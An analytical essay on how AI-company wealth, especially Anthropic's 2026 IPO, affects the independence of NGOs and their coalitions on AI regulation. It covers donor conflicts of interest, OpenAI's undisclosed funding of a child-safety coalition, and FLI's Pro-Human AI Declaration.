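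Now suppose the group is campaigning for a legal limit on AI training, and investors would knock 20% off Anthropic's price if the limit became law. The group's shares would lose $166,000 of their value. This sounds like a powerful reason to stop campaigning, but a small group can do little to change the odds. If its work makes the law one percentage point more likely, its expected loss is:

0.01 × $166,000 = $1,660.

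The larger risk is that the engineer dislikes the campaign and gives the shares to somebody else, which would cost the group $830,000. Grantees mostly face the usual risk of upsetting a donor, but these donors have a financial reason to be upset.

Regulation might also raise Anthropic's share price, for example if a testing requirement that Anthropic already met cost its rivals more. In that case, its shareholders would have a reason to fund campaigns for testing but not campaigns for a halt. An NGO judging a partner's independence would learn more by asking which laws the partner had declined to support than by asking whether it supported regulation.

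### Williams's argument and the replies

Williams argued against effective altruism in the magazine AI Frontiers on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Williams accuses effective altruists of becoming entangled with the AI industry and of being too willing to let AI inherit the future from humanity, and wants humanists to lead instead.

Anthropic's filing gives the first charge some support. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) found that the core business plan was to use AI to build better AI. The company told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. A ban on superintelligence would presumably have to stop that process, so anyone who used Anthropic shares to fund a campaign for a ban would be trying to destroy much of the value of their own gift. Some might still do it, but an NGO would be unwise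 to count on it.

Émile Torres, the philosopher who wrote about effective altruism with Gebru, goes further in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026). Torres calls Anthropic basically an effective altruist organisation and expects the IPO to bring the movement billions of dollars. The Amodeis say they are not effective altruists, and many staff may give to hospitals or universities. However, the charge of conflict of interest does not depend on what the donors call themselves, because shareholders have the same reason to dislike a ban whether or not they are longtermists.

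Williams's second charge, about handing the future to AI, concerns ideas and doesn't depend on anyone in the movement owning shares in AI companies. Not all AI safety groups hold the views Williams criticizes. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, argued in the same magazine that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with happy AIs. An NGO that shares this worry could find allies among AI safety groups.

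The best reply to the first charge is that people with AI shares have already acted against their apparent interest. Many of the AI company employees who signed the July letter calling for a slowdown presumably own shares. Anthropic has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay goes beyond the filing, in which Mowshowitz had found no willingness to slow down alone.

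None of these proposals would cost Anthropic as much as a ban. The employees asked for a rule that would bind every company, and Public First Action wants safeguards rather than a halt. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in December that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The evidence fits a narrower version of Williams's claim, that these donors will fund campaigns for moderate regulation but leave campaigns to stop AI short of money.

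Another reply is that the new money will come from many people. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the wild animal charity, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, and he expects midsize donors to matter a great deal. Anthropic's 5,300 employees will not all agree about politics, which makes it less likely that one donor could ruin a grantee by changing their mind, as Moskovitz could. But they all hold Anthropic stock, so a crash in its price would hurt all of them at the same time.

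Some campaigns don't depend on these donors. FLI, for example, refuses money from AI companies and is funded mainly by a gift that probably came from Buterin. Williams says people without AI shares should lead a campaign for a ban, and FLI already has the money to lead one.

### How NGO rules would apply

Most NGO rules on corporate money predate the wealth created by AI companies and treat a gift from Anthropic differently from a gift from its founders or staff.

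Public Citizen takes no corporate money, so it would have to refuse a gift from Anthropic. It should probably also refuse one from the Public Benefit Fund, because the fund is a company that Anthropic owns outright, despite a name that suggests a charitable foundation. Anthropic set it up as a company so that it could choose freely between forms of giving. EDRi could accept a gift from either Anthropic or the fund, within its limits on company money. Amnesty International would screen the donor first, whatever the amount.

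If Human Rights Watch were investigating OpenAI, its rule on competitors would require it to refuse Anthropic's money too. Other organisations are willing to take money from one AI company while criticising another. The San Francisco Foundation, which kept criticising OpenAI after the company subpoenaed it, has agreed to hold $50 million from Anthropic for Bay Area nonprofits. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter and similar causes.

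A founder's private foundation would cause more argument. Human Rights Watch applies its ban to a company's officers and directors, so it would refuse Dario Amodei's personal money wherever it refused Anthropic's. That could change if he left the company. Human Rights Watch also treats a shareholder as part of a company at 10% ownership, but the seven founders would hold only 1.3% each if their shares were divided equally. Their 80% pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price, which puts their combined holding at about $140 billion, or 9% of the company. Public Citizen's rule, read literally, might not cover a founder's foundation.

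None of these rules would normally stop an NGO from accepting an ordinary employee's donation, but the company's matching gift is harder to classify. In the earlier example, the engineer gave 2,500 shares and Anthropic gave 7,500, so three quarters of the donation was corporate money. Public Citizen could reasonably keep the engineer's shares and return Anthropic's. If the shares passed through a donor-advised fund, the NGO might see only the fund's name, and EDRi does not take money from donors it cannot disclose.

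Free help from an AI company can also count as funding. In June Anthropic pledged $150 million to Claude Corps, a fellowship that places people early in their careers at nonprofits to help the nonprofits use AI. An NGO that hosted a fellow would be receiving a service from Anthropic, and services are funding under the European template policy.

A foundation that controls an AI company is probably the least independent donor. OpenAI's original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, found that nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board. An NGO that bars gifts from OpenAI would have little reason to treat the foundation as a separate donor.

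### The coalition that OpenAI founded

The clearest known case of a funder driving partners away involved OpenAI. In 2025 its lobbyists opposed a California bill on children and chatbots that the advocacy group Common Sense Media had co-sponsored, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. After the governor vetoed the bill, Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure that would have let voters pass the rules directly, and OpenAI proposed a rival one.

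On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required companies to identify which users were children and give them extra protection. Common Sense Media (2026) named OpenAI in the headline of its press release, so the company's support was public.

OpenAI hid its role in the coalition that promoted these ideas. Three OpenAI lawyers set up the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition on 8 January, and OpenAI was its only funder. Emails to child safety groups in February said Common Sense sponsored the initiative. OpenAI's name appeared only in the small print of an attached flyer, where the law required it. The San Francisco Standard first reported this on 1 April in *Kids groups say they didn't know OpenAI was behind their child safety coalition*. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit* (Zukas,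 2026) gives the fullest summary of the newspaper's findings.

By March the campaign had moved from the ballot to the state legislature, and its emails asked groups to endorse a list of policy principles. The emails no longer included the small print mentioning OpenAI, and the coalition's homepage and member list did not mention the company either. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* adds that, according to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI had pledged $10 million to promote the act, though it is unclear how much of this went to the coalition. An NBC Bay Area report, summarised in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, wrongly described OpenAI as joining forces with the coalition.

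Two of the fourteen organisations on the coalition's list resigned when they learned that OpenAI was behind it. Another found out only when the Standard's reporter called. An unnamed nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails misleading. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, discovered OpenAI's involvement before joining and declined. Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* that Golin declined because he thought parents, advocates and health professionals should decide how to regulate AI, not the industry.

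Zukas works for a company that sells VPNs, which people can use to get around age checks, and he is hostile to the measure. But Gizmodo's and Wilkins's accounts agree with his on the main facts. Zukas and Gizmodo both point out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is also involved in a business that sells age verification. This gave groups another reason to ask who had written the principles.

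The Standard described the principles as vague but fairly uncontroversial. Two organisations accepted the text, then left when they learned who had paid for the campaign. This makes the case unusually informative, because it comes close to testing whether an NGO would reject a proposal it likes because of the funder.

However, the two organisations learned at the same time who the donor was, that it was a company the rules would govern, and that somebody had kept this from them. Any of these discoveries could have prompted their reaction. Many child safety groups also already had grievances against OpenAI. On 17 March, the day the coalition launched publicly, the privacy group EPIC (2026) announced that it had joined others in asking OpenAI to withdraw the ballot measure. Their letter said that at least seven families had sued the company over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations linked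 to ChatGPT.

Golin's refusal helps to separate these explanations. Golin had not yet lent Fairplay's name to the coalition, and the stated objection was to a company writing its own rules. Openness would not have removed that objection. A week after the exposure, Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026) accused Altman of professing concern for children to win good publicity. But twelve of the fourteen organisations had not resigned when the story came out. Some may have known about OpenAI and not minded, and others may still have been deciding.

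The OpenAI case is weak evidence about effective altruist donors, because Coefficient Giving is not an AI company and a law on chatbots would not apply to it. The case is more relevant to a group that relies on donations from Anthropic's staff and asks NGOs to endorse an AI bill, since those donors' wealth depends on a company that the bill would regulate. If such a group named its funders in the first email, it would lose partners who object to those funders, as OpenAI would have lost Golin, but it would not lose those who object only to secrecy about the money.

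OpenAI has since been more open. In August, it wrote to the governor under its own name to support another bill on children and chatbots (OpenAI, 2026), and in November it publicly committed $2 million to research on AI and children's safety.

### The Guardrails Alliance

The Guardrails Alliance could be seen as an attempt to campaign for AI regulation without any of these donors. Two progressive organisers, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched it in June 2026 as a super PAC, a political fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates. Technology workers and labour unions back it. According to TechCrunch's *A tech worker-backed PAC is bringing a $5M knife*, it had about $5 million at launch and presented itself as a populist movement funded by small donations.

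Thomas told The New York Times that people could still stop an "autocratic takeover" by the Trump administration and the technology sector. She called the fund a political home for people worried about how "the anti-regulation AI tech sector" was trying to manipulate elections. Her target was Leading the Future, the industry-backed fund. She did not mention effective altruism, Coefficient Giving or Anthropic. Her statements show that she wanted an alternative to the industry's money, but not that she was avoiding AI safety donors.

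In its first campaign, the fund spent $250,000 supporting Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York whom Leading the Future had attacked, Blavity reported. Public First Action, backed by Anthropic, also supported Bores. This suggests that Anthropic's support for Bores did not deter the Alliance or its union backers, though it was not a partnership, since groups can favour the same candidate without sharing money or plans.

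The Alliance's choice of donors may have been practical. Unions and technology workers already knew and trusted organisers like Thomas and Hunt-Hendrix, who may never have needed to ask Coefficient Giving for funding. Some of the Alliance's supporters also work for AI companies, and if they are paid partly in shares, their donations involve a smaller version of the same conflict of interest. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action was eight times what the Alliance had at its launch, so staying apart from such donors left the Alliance with much less to spend.

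## Who has signed and campaigned with whom, 2023 to 2026

None of the usual AI safety donors fund the Guardrails Alliance, but some of its backers work with groups that those donors do fund. One such backer, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), helped draft and then signed a declaration that FLI released in March 2026. Signature lists are public, so readers can check many other NGOs for similar links.

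The table lists eight statements, bills and coalitions. Its last column covers five large rights organisations: Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, the ACLU, EFF and Access Now. Among the convenors, the AI Now Institute is a New York research group that studies AI's effects on society and criticises the industry's power. Project Liberty, another convenor, was founded by the property billionaire Frank McCourt and campaigns for people to control their own data online.

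| Date | Joint effort | Convenor | Convenor's main donors | Established organisations that took part | The five large NGOs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | FLI | Buterin | Individuals signed | Not applicable |
| October 2023 | Letter on the UK's AI summit | Trades Union Congress, Connected by Data, Open Rights Group | Union dues, foundations, members | AFL-CIO and many others | Amnesty signed |
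| 2024 | SB 1047 in California | Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, Encode, Economic Security California Action | Open Philanthropy and Tallinn, for the AI safety groups | Economic Security California Action, SAG-AFTRA, National Organization for Women | None co-sponsored it |
| May 2025 | Letter against a ban on state AI laws | Demand Progress | Foundations and small donors | Southern Poverty Law Center, Economic Policy Institute | The ACLU also opposed the ban |
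| July 2025 | People's AI Action Plan | AI Now Institute and others | Foundations such as Ford and MacArthur | Public Citizen, AFT, Color of Change, EPIC | None signed |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | FLI | Lightcone, probably from Buterin's gift | Individuals signed | Not applicable |
| March 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration | FLI | Lightcone, probably from Buterin's gift | Public Citizen, AFT, Common Cause, SAG-AFTRA, Ekō | None signed |
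| September 2026 | Pro-Human AI Coalition | FLI, Project Liberty, Omidyar Network and others | The Buterin, McCourt and Omidyar fortunes | Atlantic Council, Aspen Digital | Amnesty, the ACLU and Access Now are not members |

### Early letters and a California bill

FLI's pause letter and its statement on superintelligence are weak evidence about NGOs, because individuals signed them. The statement called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Hardin (2026) notes in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* that the statement's first signatories included Steve Bannon and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and former UN human rights chief. Somebody in Robinson's position can sign a letter without asking a board or explaining it to members.

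The October 2023 letter came from the NGOs' side. More than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to the British prime minister to protest about the upcoming Bletchley Park summit on the dangers of the most advanced AI. They called the summit a missed opportunity, complained that large technology companies dominated it, and wanted a say for the workers and communities that AI was already affecting. Amnesty and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, both signed. The European AI & Society Fund had made much the same complaint about FLI a few months earlier, but this letter was directed at a government and the companies it had invited.

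Economic Security California Action, an established group, co-sponsored California's SB 1047 with Encode and the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside organisations that help write it and lobby for it. Economic Security California Action is part of a progressive network best known for promoting a guaranteed income. Chris Hughes, who co-founded Facebook with Moskovitz, had helped start the network. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, and the National Organization for Women later urged Governor Newsom to sign the bill.

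This campaign is also evidence about whether FTX money deterred partners, since FTX had given the Center for AI Safety millions of dollars. Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, fifteen months after FTX failed and less than four months after FTX's new management asked a court for a subpoena against the Center. Economic Security California Action still publicly joined the Center in the campaign. It is only one group, and its own link to a Facebook fortune may make it less concerned than most about where a partner's money comes from. But the campaign came two years before FLI's declaration, even though FLI, unlike the Center, had taken no large FTX grant.

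In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, drafted a protest letter that more than 100 organisations signed, and the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. AI safety groups also fought the ban because they wanted to keep state rules on the most advanced models, while civil rights groups wanted to preserve state protections against discrimination. Leicht's *The Flood* describes the resulting alliance as "almost impossibly broad", with members including child safety groups, labour unions and populists.

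Civil rights groups have also continued to defend state protections through their own networks. In December 2025, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2025) published a joint statement against an executive order that tried to weaken those protections. The following July, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), which has more than 240 member organisations, asked a commission of House Democrats in a letter to keep preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law, out of any AI bill.

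### The meeting in New Orleans

In January 2026 about 90 people met privately at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that guests did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room. The guests included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, Trump supporters, and progressives who had recruited Bernie Sanders to run for president. The participants who spoke to Nguyen said that Max Tegmark, FLI's co-founder, had invited them. Joe Allen of Humans First had also attended an earlier trial meeting in Manhattan.

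FLI invited nobody from the AI industry. This was a change from its 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, which produced 23 principles for AI research that Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed. Emilia Javorsky, who runs FLI's futures programme, called the exclusion "a very deliberate design choice". She told Nguyen that companies ended up dominating other events because of their size, weight and "funding capabilities".

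The participants agreed on more than they had expected. Even the least popular position in the declaration won the approval of 94% of those present. FLI published the result on 4 March. Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles under five themes:

| Theme | Principles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | No superintelligence without scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
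| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No government bailouts for AI corporations |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | Tests of chatbots for harm to mental health before release |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI |
| Responsibility and accountability | 7 | Criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm |

Almost all the demands that distinguish AI safety groups, such as an off-switch and a ban on systems that can copy themselves, are in the first theme. A consumer group or a teachers' union could have made many of the other demands.

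FLI also asked little of signatories. They agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, and only FLI's name is on the preamble. The Project Liberty Institute signed with a published reservation about the sections on liability and competition. An NGO whose lawyers disliked one principle could have done the same.

The preamble condemns an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. Gebru and Torres have accused longtermists of sympathy with that idea for years. FLI, which Gebru and her co-authors called a longtermist organisation in 2023, was now campaigning against it. An NGO that signed in 2026 was therefore not endorsing longtermism, though critics may doubt that FLI has changed its views.

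### Who signed

The list of signatories that accompanied Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) includes several organisations far older than the debate about AI risk. Public Citizen, Common Cause, the AFT and SAG-AFTRA signed, as did Progressive Democrats of America and the Demand Progress Education Fund. PauseAI, Encode and ControlAI are on the same list. Public Citizen's co-presidents also signed as individuals.

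FLI at first overstated its labour support. Nguyen's article originally listed the AFL-CIO as a signatory, based on information from FLI, but was later corrected because the signatory was the separate AFL-CIO Tech Institute. The difference matters to the AFL-CIO because its member unions may disagree about AI.

The list's length is a poor measure of its weight, because its more than 200 entries include duplicates, a travel website and a sports photography business. Effective Altruism Estonia is listed on the same page as Public Citizen, so anyone at Public Citizen who worried about being associated with effective altruists could have seen it there.

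Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, is the most surprising individual signatory. Whittaker co-founded AI Now, which did not sign, and in 2023 objected when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton treated AI's existing harms as less serious than its threat to humanity's existence. Whittaker's signature suggests that a critic of the extinction argument can accept FLI as a convenor when the text also covers privacy and corporate power.

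FLI backed the declaration with a survey of 1,004 likely voters, of whom 80% preferred its approach and 10% preferred fast development with few rules. The choice was lopsided because the first option combined human control with protection for children, strong privacy rights and corporate accountability, a package few people would object to. The more specific questions are better evidence. On one of them, 69% supported prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe, while 9% did not. An NGO's director could use these figures to reassure a nervous board that the principles are popular, but they don't show whether supporters would mind who paid for the campaign.

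### What participants said about FLI's money

The participants did not mention FLI's donors to Nguyen. Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, gave practical reasons for the union's involvement. She had spent months talking with Tegmark and found that FLI's views closely matched the union's guidelines for AI in schools. She said the AFT could put only so much pressure on legislators alone, but a group of unions and religious organisations with some conservative allies would make them nervous.

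Alan Minsky of Progressive Democrats of America attacked Altman and Musk for their "utter contempt for the average person's welfare" but did not mention that Musk was FLI's first big donor. Allen came closest to discussing funding, telling the meeting that nobody could engineer a movement of this kind with money or media. FLI was then about to spend up to $8 million on advertising in five states.

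This silence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who went to New Orleans had already decided that they could work with FLI, and anyone put off by its donors would have stayed at home. Reporters also may not have asked. The participants did know that FLI was involved, since its co-founder had invited them and its name is on the document. Members of the child safety coalition that OpenAI secretly funded had no chance to know who was behind it.

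### A public campaign and a permanent coalition

Ekō, the campaign group that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, has campaigned as well as signed. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) asks the public to add their names and promises that the declaration's organisers will deliver the names to governments and companies. Ekō says the organisers asked it to help build the largest public campaign on AI in history. This is a joint campaign, the third of the four steps of partnership.

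Ekō rewrote the argument for its own supporters. Its appeal opens with "Billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" and moves on to surveillance, energy bills and nurses who have lost work to AI. Ekō, which had campaigned against Musk, now promotes a text from an institute that his money helped to launch. It relies mainly on small online donations and would quickly lose income if its supporters objected to its partners, so it evidently did not expect them to object.

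Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced the Pro-Human AI Coalition on 15 September. The coalition is meant to last longer than a petition, and it plans to coordinate policy work, test campaign messages and help countries other than the United States and China cooperate. McCourt and FLI's Anthony Aguirre are among its five co-founders. The steering committee consists of FLI, Project Liberty, the Omidyar Network, the Canadian research institute Mila and Ergo Impact. The coalition's members include the Atlantic Council, Aspen Digital and an AI governance programme at Oxford, which are closer to think tanks than to human rights campaigns.

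The Omidyar Network's involvement may matter most to established NGOs, because it funds many of them. Its chief executive publicly signed FLI's declaration three years after Politico revealed a RAND scientist's email to Omidyar. Omidyar was already using language similar to FLI's. When Omidyar and its partners announced the Humanity AI fund, Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* quoted Omidyar's president saying that technology "must be steered by humans, not the other way around".

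An NGO funded by Omidyar would now find it awkward to argue that FLI is an unacceptable partner, and might wonder whether Omidyar expects it to join. Francis's history of the NAACP is a reason to take that worry seriously, though Omidyar has not publicly made membership a condition of any grant.

### The five missing names

None of the five large rights organisations signed FLI's declaration or the People's AI Action Plan, which AI Now Institute launched with dozens of progressive groups in response to the Trump administration's policy. FLI, the Center for AI Safety, Encode and PauseAI took no part in the plan, so effective altruism's money does not explain the ACLU's absence from it. That weakens the suspicion that FLI's donors put the five off the declaration.

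An organization missing from a list of signatories may not have refused to sign. FLI's guest list is private, so outsiders cannot tell whether Amnesty declined an invitation or never received one. Large NGOs may also need approval from several departments before they sign anything, and they have less to gain from joining a long list because they already have access to officials. Likewise, PauseAI's absence from a list does not show that it objects to the Ford Foundation.

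The ACLU has other ways to act with allies on AI. The letterhead of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights lists the ACLU's executive director as a board member, alongside Weingarten and the president of Common Cause. Two of the three organisations signed FLI's declaration. All three belong to the Leadership Conference, which accepted a grant from Open Philanthropy in 2020, so the ACLU is less likely to object strictly to AI safety donors.

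The text of the declaration may be a bigger obstacle. None of its 33 principles mentions discrimination, policing or immigration enforcement, which are central to the work of the ACLU and Amnesty. In its July letter, the Leadership Conference asked for compulsory bias tests and legal liability for systems that hurt some groups more than others. The omission probably made it easier for Bannon and the conservative Institute for Family Studies to sign. If so, FLI chose a wider political range of signatories over the issues that civil rights organisations care about most.

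EFF might well have objected to a different part of the declaration, which calls for clear labels on any AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work. In 2018 EFF fought parts of a California bill on labelling bots because it feared for anonymous speech. Many digital rights groups also dislike age checks, which some proposals to protect children from chatbots would require.

Bannon is among the other signatories, and he defends treatment of migrants that Human Rights Watch and Amnesty have spent years opposing. Their members are far more likely to recognise his name than Buterin's, and a director who feared an angry reaction would probably think of Bannon first.

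### FLI and the campaign against killer robots

Human Rights Watch and Amnesty have both worked with FLI on another issue through the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seeks a treaty on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch helped found the campaign in 2012 and coordinated it for years, and Amnesty belongs to its leadership. FLI also joined. It had already organised an open letter against such weapons in 2015, and in November 2017 it released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of tiny drones that hunt people down. The film was shown during UN arms talks in Geneva that month.

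FLI's main donors at that time were Musk, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. Two organisations with careful rules about their own income therefore spent years in a coalition with a group funded mainly by technology fortunes and effective altruist grants.

The comparison is limited because few people outside the movement had heard of effective altruism in 2017, and Musk was much less divisive then. Still, FLI did not later have to explain an FTX scandal of its own, and Buterin's 2021 gift, if anything, made it less dependent on effective altruists.

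The killer robots campaign differed in two other, more instructive ways. The NGOs had started it, chosen its demands and set its rules before FLI arrived, so FLI could not present its own priorities as theirs. Killer robots are also a human rights issue in the ordinary sense. A lawyer at Human Rights Watch doesn't have to decide how likely AI is to end humanity before asking whether a weapon can tell a soldier from a civilian. FLI contributed well-known scientists and publicity, which the NGOs lacked.

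An AI safety group that wants to partner with these organisations could follow that example. It might join an existing campaign, such as one against automated surveillance, and accept the NGOs' terms instead of inviting them to sign a text about the whole future of AI.

### NGOs that joined one list or both

If AI safety donors deter NGOs, progressive organisations should work more readily with groups that don't have them. AI Now and FLI allow a rough comparison, because each recruited widely among American organisations within eight months. AI Now's release names 88 members of the People's AI Action Plan. At least eleven of them also signed FLI's declaration:

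- Public Citizen, the AFT, Ekō and the Demand Progress Education Fund;
- the Economic Security Project, TechEquity and the Tech Oversight Project;
- the Tech Justice Law Project, Open MIC, AI for the People and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy.

FLI's donors did not stop these eleven from signing. The declaration's text could explain the absence of the other 77, seven eighths of AI Now's list, about as well as the donors could. FLI's principles leave out racial discrimination, which Color of Change and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law work on, and the environment, which Friends of the Earth and the Climate Justice Alliance work on. Color of Change also once accepted money through Open Philanthropy, so it would be odd if it now refused to sign because of FLI's much weaker connection to the same donor.

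The research institutes are the most likely to have deeper objections. AI Now, Data & Society, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, all joined the plan, and none signed the declaration. Their staff know the arguments about longtermism best, while the unions and consumer groups that did sign have much less at stake in that dispute. This pattern suggests a disagreement over ideas, but the institutes' staff also know who funds those ideas, so objections to the funding could also explain it.

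The comparison is also unfair to FLI, and none of these lists is a clean test. AI Now's plan attacked Trump's policy in terms that suited nearly every progressive group, while FLI asked the same groups to appear beside Bannon and Glenn Beck. FLI's declaration also included a ban on superintelligence, which AI Now's plan did not.

The AFT and the American Association of University Professors both back the Guardrails Alliance and joined AI Now's plan, but only the AFT signed FLI's declaration. The professors' association is affiliated with the AFT and may have been content to let the larger union sign, so its absence isn't clear evidence of a disagreement over donors.

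Some on the left are hostile to effective altruism. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* repeats an anonymous former Biden official's remark to Politico that people in left-wing Washington "think EAs are the devil". The official may have exaggerated. Leicht expects left-wing populists to have no interest in groups with ties to AI companies. That seems a more plausible barrier, because the populists want to regulate the AI industry. FLI refuses money from AI companies, so it is better placed to work with them than groups that rely on Anthropic's staff.

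### AI safety groups' own doubts

The AI safety groups created some of the distance between the two sides. For years, many of their members thought public campaigns were a distraction, or even dangerous. They preferred to persuade researchers, executives and officials in private, partly because publicity about superintelligence might encourage more companies to build it. According to Transformer, when 17 prominent AI safety experts were surveyed about the field's mistakes, two of their main complaints were overly theoretical arguments and insularity.

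They also feared that if a bill covered job losses, deepfakes and data centres as well as extinction, its sponsors might drop the extinction clause to save the others. The fear is reasonable, since existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 poll. But the same result is also a reason to seek allies. Alex McCoy, who worked on left-wing alliances for Humans First, argued that Congress would listen to whichever organised groups turned up, and that AI safety groups could not match the industry's money without allies who had members.

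Broad alliances can also embarrass a cautious organisation. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to reach the general public, but parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he described burning down AI laboratories as the "proper reaction" to the AI race. Sherman said he regretted his words. The episode might have worried an established NGO considering a partnership with the Center more than anything about the Center's finances.

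Humans First shows how hard it is to keep left and right in one organisation. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that the group held a meeting in a New York church hall in March 2026 with Allen and Jeremy Ornstein, an organiser from the climate group Sunrise Movement. A month later, Humans First relaunched as a movement of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, who helped organise the rally before the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

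Kremer blamed the split on differences in language and working methods, and said she had taken no money from Moskovitz and did not know who he was. Spitfire News had already noticed that Trump supporters filled the group's social media pages while its organisers were still calling it nonpartisan. A progressive group therefore had plenty of reason to leave, regardless of funding. Yet Humans First and Progressive Democrats of America both remained on FLI's declaration, evidently finding it much easier to agree on a text than to work together.

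Leicht objects that alliances limit what AI safety groups can accept. In 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft bill of nearly 300 pages. It would have turned the strongest state rules on advanced AI into federal law and given more money to the government body that tests AI models. In return, it would have ended many state laws on AI development, as companies had long wanted.

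Prominent AI safety groups rejected that deal outright, though somebody who cared only about catastrophic risk might have taken it or at least bargained over it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is linked to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan that attacked preemption and ignored the bill's safety rules. Leicht thinks the safety groups were tied to the unions, child safety groups and populists who had helped them defeat the ban on state laws in 2025. In his view, those allies would never trade state laws for narrow rules on advanced models. He worries that AI safety groups will end up behaving like "three labor unions in a trenchcoat".

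Leicht liked the draft and admits to some bias. He grants that the groups had a serious case, since they expected better terms later and no Democrat can easily pass a technology law against the wishes of labour and child safety campaigners. Still, the advertisements are a sign of how much the alliance had changed the groups. In 2024 Encode and the Center for AI Safety had sponsored a bill about catastrophes. Two years later a leading AI safety group was warning voters about civil rights violations. Any group that now accepted a deal on preemption would risk losing the NGOs it had recently won over.
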